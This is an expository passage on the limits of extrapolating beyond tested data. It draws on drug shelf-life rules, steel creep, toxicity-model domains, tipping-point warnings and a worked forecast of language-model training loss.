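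RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that ICH published a new guideline on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the draft of April 2025. That draft, ICH's *Stability Studies for Drug Substances and Drug Products*, kept the existing limit on extrapolation, which is twice the period covered by the data and no more than 12 months beyond it. The table gives the draft's main limits for synthetic chemicals. A company should check them against the final text before using them.

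| Storage and evidence | Longest shelf life | Most time beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, little or no change | 2 times the data | 12 months |
| Room temperature, some change, with statistical support | 2 times the data | 12 months |
| Room temperature, some change, no statistical analysis | 1.5 times the data | 6 months |
| Refrigerated, little or no change | 1.5 times the data | 6 months |
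| Room temperature, significant change in both the hot test and a milder one | the data only | none |
| Refrigerated, significant change when warmed | the data only | none |

The hot test lets chemists extrapolate as far as they do. For a product kept at room temperature, it usually means six months at 40 °C. A reaction with a typical activation energy (about 83 kilojoules per mole) runs five times as fast at 40 °C as at 25 °C, so six months at 40 °C cause as much degradation as 30 months at 25 °C. A 24-month shelf life is therefore within the tested range when measured by how far the reaction has gone. This only works if the same reaction dominates at both temperatures. ICH does not apply these limits to biological products such as proteins, partly because they break down in different ways.

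Even without the caps, the usual calculation is cautious. Suppose a drug loses 0.2 per cent of its strength each month and has to stay above 95 per cent. The fitted line reaches 95 per cent after 25 months, but the company must use the point where the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the average falls to that level. With five readings over the first year and a random error of 0.3 points, that happens in less than 20 months. The company repeats this for every property that might change and uses the shortest time.

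ICH limits extrapolation because a company can check whether a straight line fits its readings, but beyond the last reading "no such internal check is possible", although knowledge of similar products may support the trend. The company must therefore keep testing after the drug goes on sale, and act if the later readings don't follow the line.

### Steel and chemicals

Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, a process called creep, and eventually breaks. Designers want fossil-fuel power stations to last 20 to 40 years and nuclear ones 60 to 80, and nobody can test a steel for that long before building with it. By custom, engineers extrapolate to about three times the length of their longest tests. To estimate a steel's strength at 100,000 hours (about 11 years), they need tests of nearly four years, and for 300,000 hours they need tests of more than 11 years.

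Engineers also shorten tests by raising the temperature. In a common rule of thumb, the Larson-Miller parameter, a given load breaks a steel at a fixed value of T(20 + log₁₀ t), where T is the absolute temperature and t is the time in hours. By this rule, a test of about 4,400 hours at 650 °C is equivalent to one of 100,000 hours at 600 °C.

Limiting extrapolation to three times the test duration did not prevent every bad prediction. In the 1980s and 1990s, metallurgists developed steels with 9 to 12 per cent chromium that did very well in tests lasting a year or two. Fine nitride particles gave these steels much of their strength. In several of the 12 per cent steels, a different nitride called the Z phase slowly formed and used up the fine particles, and the steel then weakened much faster than the early results implied. If a change like this begins after 15,000 hours, an extrapolation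 from 10,000 hours of tests to 30,000 stays within the limit but can still be badly wrong.

Grade 92, a steel with 9 per cent chromium, suffers less from the Z phase, but longer tests lowered its estimated strength too. In 1999 European assessors estimated that it could bear 123 megapascals for 100,000 hours at 600 °C, and in 2005 they cut the estimate to 113. The reduction was only 8 per cent, but creep life depends steeply on stress. If life varies as the inverse tenth power of stress, steel loaded to the old figure would last about 43,000 hours. Designers commonly take a third off the average strength as a safety margin, which is more than enough to cover an error of this size.

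Regulators of chemicals ask a different question, which is whether a substance resembles the ones already tested. Toxicologists have formulas that predict how poisonous a new chemical is from its structure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) holds that a formula used for regulation should have a defined *applicability domain*, the set of chemicals for which its predictions are considered reliable. There is no single agreed way to draw the boundary. One method uses *leverage*, which measures how far a case is from the middle of the data. For a straight line, the leverage of a case at x₀ is

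h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx,

which is the part of the earlier formula for prediction error that comes from fitting the line. A common warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted constants. For ten readings at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the warning level is 0.6, and a case reaches it at x = 11.9. Taking forty readings at the same ten positions does not move that boundary, because both the leverage and the warning level fall to a quarter. A researcher who wants a wider domain has to test more varied chemicals.

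None of these numbers follows from a general theory of extrapolation. For someone who knows nothing about the material, the formula T/(T + t) gives a rule an even chance of lasting twice the tested period and a one-in-three chance of lasting three times as long. No regulator would accept an even chance that a medicine still works. The limits are tolerable because people know a good deal about how drugs decay and steels creep, and because they keep testing afterwards. In a field without that knowledge, a factor of two or three would lack its main justification.

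### Measuring the gap and looking for nearby data

In a field without established limits, the first step is to find the variable through which the causes act. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated machines in *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems*. In one example, a motor drives a load through gears, and they want to predict the system's motion when the motor has an untested moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in spin). The equations use the inverse of inertia, so before extrapolating they look for a variable in which the system's behaviour changes almost linearly. Their errors were below 1 per cent across this system and a simulated gas-driven power plant. They also trained a second model to predict the size of the error.

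The choice of scale can considerably change the length of the gap between the tested range and the target. Suppose someone has tested inertias from 1 to 2 and wants a prediction for 10. Measured by inertia, the gap is eight times as long as the tested range. Measured by the inverse of inertia, the tests run from 1 down to 0.5 and the target is at 0.1, so the gap is a little shorter than the tested range. But the new scale needs a physical reason, because someone who is free to choose the scale afterwards can make any gap look short. For example, if the data run from 1 to 10, even infinity is only 0.1 beyond them on the scale of 1/x.

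The next check is whether any data lie near the target. An analyst can count the observations close to the target using King and Zeng's distance, which measures the difference on each variable as a share of that variable's range. A drug trial with 400 patients is little help in treating a 78-year-old with poor kidneys if only two of the patients were over 75 with poor kidneys.

A variable that never changed in the data is easy to miss. If nobody in the trial took blood thinners, the range of that variable is zero and the distance formula would divide by zero, so an analyst will probably leave the variable out. The calculation can then show many close matches for a patient who takes blood thinners. It helps to list, before calculating anything, what was the same in every test but will be different in the new case.

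### Rival formulas and backtests

The next check is to fit several defensible formulas and see where their predictions diverge. *Extrapolation and interpolation* uses cancer risk from radiation as an example. The data come from accidents with doses of about 100 to 1,000 rad (an older unit), but most people want to know about doses below 1 rad. The usual assumption is that risk is proportional to dose, at 0.08 per cent per rad. If 50,000 people each absorb an extra 0.2 rad, this gives 8 additional cancers.

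Two rival rules fit the high-dose data almost as well as the proportional rule. In one, the first 5 rad are harmless and the risk then rises at the proportional rule's rate. In the other, the risk has an extra component that quickly rises to 0.4 per cent and stays there. Each differs from the proportional rule by about 5 per cent at 100 rad and 0.5 per cent at 1,000 rad, differences that accident records could never detect. For the 50,000 people, the first rival gives no additional cancers and the second gives 44. We also know that no extra radiation means no extra risk, so the case lies between two known points, but this still doesn't settle the answer.

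Chemists use this kind of disagreement to mark the edge of an applicability domain. In 2008 Igor Tetko and colleagues compared several ways of flagging unreliable predictions of chemicals' toxicity to a single-celled pond organism, and found that the spread among different models' predictions worked best. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models fitted to the same data by people with the same training can share a mistake.

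A backtest can show how wrong the chosen formula tends to be. The hidden data should be the most extreme readings, since hiding a random tenth only tests interpolation. The backtest should also extrapolate by the same ratio as the real forecast. Someone with data from 1 to 100 who wants a prediction for 1,000 could hide everything above 10, fit the rest and predict the value at 100, so that both predictions extend the data by a factor of ten. The backtest may look worse, however, because it starts from a shorter record.

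Trying several formulas and keeping the one that best predicts the hidden data spoils a backtest, because the hidden data then become part of the fit. Several backtests from overlapping stretches of one record are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a single unusual stretch affects most of them.

No backtest can reveal a change that lies beyond all the data. The rule "cooler water is denser" passes every backtest on measurements between 20 and 90 °C, however we split them, but it fails below 4 °C. More data can also make a forecast worse. ICH warns that when a drug's decay has levelled off, readings from the level part can make a fitted straight line too shallow, so that it overestimates the shelf life.

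### Mechanisms and stages

For each known influence that the formula omits, we can estimate how large its effect would be at the target, as Langley could have done for the absorption that bent his curve. We can also ask whether the trend depends on using up something that will run out. It can also help to run what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, in which people imagine that the forecast has failed and write down the most likely reason. Someone doing this for Thomson's estimate of the Earth's age might well have written that the inside of the Earth could flow.

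A large safety margin does not replace this step. In 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill within hours. Researchers later traced the failure to a type of immune cell that carries the antibody's target in people but not in the monkeys used for testing. The monkey tests therefore did not cover the mechanism that made the men ill.

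The same trial shows why people should extend a rule in stages and wait for each result. The doctors dosed the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly to learn from the first man's reaction. If they had waited a day, one man would have been harmed instead of six. Regulators now generally expect doctors to wait after dosing the first person in such trials.

Stages also have to be short enough that a failure is survivable and long enough to provide useful evidence. If rival formulas differ by less than the measurement error at the next stage, testing there cannot distinguish between them, though it may still reveal an unexpected break in the pattern.

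### Warnings of a critical point

Some critical points may be detectable before a system reaches them. As a bowl slowly becomes shallower, a ball inside it wanders farther from the bottom after each small push and takes longer to return. Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same pattern in lakes, fisheries and ocean currents. As a system approaches one common kind of tipping point, its recovery rate λ falls towards zero, the variance of its fluctuations grows in proportion to 1/λ, and each reading becomes more like the one before.

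The theory also suggests how to predict the date of the tipping point. If conditions change steadily, the square of the recovery rate, λ², falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the tipping point. If the recovery rate has fallen from 1 to 0.8 over 50 years, its square has fallen from 1 to 0.64 and should reach zero in another 89 years. But an error of 10 per cent in the latest estimate, which would be very good for a natural system, means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88, and the time left anywhere from 54 to 172 years.

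In *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point and systems that were not, and checked how well the usual early warning indicators distinguished them. The error rates could be high even under favourable assumptions. A method that compared explicit models of the two situations did better.

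False alarms matter most when tipping points are rare. If one lake in twenty is close to collapse, and an indicator catches 80 per cent of those while raising a false alarm for 30 per cent of the others, only about one alarm in eight is real.

In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, also from 2012, Boettiger and Hastings questioned the historical evidence for these signals. Researchers often study records known to end in a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not becoming less stable and selected the runs in which chance alone had caused a collapse. These runs showed apparent warning signals unusually often, because a system drifting out of its normal state by chance looks much like one losing stability. Signals found in records chosen this way are therefore poor evidence that the method can predict collapses.

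In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north would collapse around 2057, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, applied the same approach to other temperature records, with different ways of filling their gaps, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They also objected that the method assumes both that the past trend will continue and that temperatures in one patch of ocean represent the whole current. They did not conclude that the current is safe. The Ditlevsens' range, like Thomson's for the age of the Earth, covered only errors that could arise if all the assumptions were right.

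Many critical points give no such warning. Water at 0 °C is still stable against small disturbances, and very pure water can stay liquid far below that temperature, so watching it more closely does not show that ice is about to form. Although a warning signal justifies extra care, the lack of one is little reason to be less careful.

### A worked case: from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer has trained language models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations and is considering a run of 10²⁶. The run is worth the money if the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) is below 1.75, and the engineers claim it will be.

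The effects of compute depend on how many times it is multiplied, so powers of ten are a sensible scale. The rule has held over two powers of ten and must hold over three more. Before we use any knowledge of mechanism, the formula T/(T + t), with T = 2 and t = 3, gives it a 40 per cent chance of lasting. If we counted single operations instead, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

The engineers used L = E + (2.6 − E)x^(−b), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run and E is the irreducible loss. Their measurements don't determine E. Each version in the table has a value of b that makes it pass through the same losses at both ends of the tested range.

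| Operations | Loss if E = 1.2 | Loss if E = 1.5 | Loss if E = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (tested) | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10²² (tested) | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| 10²³ (tested) | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.79 |

If repeated runs of the same size differ by about 1 per cent, the tests cannot distinguish between these three versions, even though only two of them make the large run worthwhile.

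With its present data, the developer cannot backtest over a factor of 1,000. It can only fit the two smaller runs and predict the third, which is ten times larger. But runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations would together use about a thousandth of the compute of the 10²³ run. Fitting those three and predicting the loss at 10²³ would match the real problem, because the tested range would span a factor of 100 and the prediction would reach a factor of 1,000 beyond it. If the prediction missed by 4 per cent, a similar miss at 10²⁶ would shift the middle forecast to somewhere between 1.64 and 1.78.

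If the same rule fitted all the runs from 10¹⁸ up, the tested range would be five powers of ten, and T/(T + t) would rise to 63 per cent. That is probably too high for evidence from runs that use so little compute, because the most likely causes of failure lie at the large end and very small models have peculiarities of their own.

One such cause is a shortage of text. At the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, a run of 10²³ operations needs about 0.6 trillion tokens and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 18 trillion. Suppose the developer has 6 trillion tokens of good text and no earlier run has repeated any text. The large run would have to use each token three times, a change that a comparison of compute alone would miss. The developer can test the effect of repetition with little compute by training a model with 10²² operations on a third of the usual text, repeated three times. This would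 provide a first measurement of the effect, though it wouldn't show whether repetition does more harm to larger models.

The developer could then train a model with 10²⁴ operations and another with 10²⁵, which together cost 11 per cent as much as the final run. By the same formula, the rule has a 67 per cent chance of holding for the first step, 75 per cent for the second and 80 per cent for the third, which multiply to give the original 40 per cent. If it holds for the first two, its chance of holding for the final run is 80 per cent. The run of 10²⁵ is also the first that clearly separates the three versions. If the irreducible loss is 1.6, the loss would be about 1.82 in that run and almost exactly 1.75 in the final run, so a loss above 1.82 at 10²⁵ would count strongly against going ahead.

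Evidence from other work should also change the starting figure of 40 per cent. Other teams have forecast loss accurately over gaps of several hundred and more, so a well-tuned forecast of loss should get a higher probability. Claims that the new model will pass a particular exam or be safe need separate estimates, because scores on single tasks follow simple curves much less often than loss does, and these runs barely test safety.

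### Using a provisional conclusion

People who use a provisional conclusion should state the tested range with it. "The loss will be 1.71" leaves out the range and conditions a developer needs to judge the prediction. It would be better to write that runs from 10²¹ to 10²³ operations, none of which repeated its text, suggest a loss between 1.6 and 1.8 at 10²⁶ if the same kind of curve continues. A reader who knows that the larger run will repeat text can then see that it differs from the tested runs.

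The interval also has to allow for a wrong formula. A reasonable minimum is to cover every rival formula that the data and known mechanisms have not ruled out. If backtests missed by more than the calculated error, the interval should be widened in proportion. Even then, its stated coverage applies only if one of those formulas is right. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of that, and the interval has 95 per cent coverage under those formulas. The chance that one of them is right and the interval contains the result is then only about 71 per cent, so calling it a 95 per cent interval would be misleading. It is clearer to report separately the interval and the chance that none of the formulas is right.

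Before making the claim, the developer should name the observation that would overturn it, in this case a loss above 1.82 at 10²⁵ operations, because people can usually find a reason to dismiss a disappointing result after an expensive run. The test also has to be able to fail before the full 10²⁶ operations have been run, while stopping would still save money.

A provisional conclusion can support a plan, but any further conclusion drawn from it should account for its full range of plausible values. If the developer uses the predicted loss to estimate sales, and the sales to decide how many data centres to build, it should do the calculation for losses of 1.62 and 1.79 as well as 1.71, and prefer contracts it can cancel. Drug regulators set a good example. A company with 12 months of readings may sell a drug with a 24-month shelf life, but it may not then treat those 24 months as data and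 ask for 36, because only months of actual storage count towards the limit.
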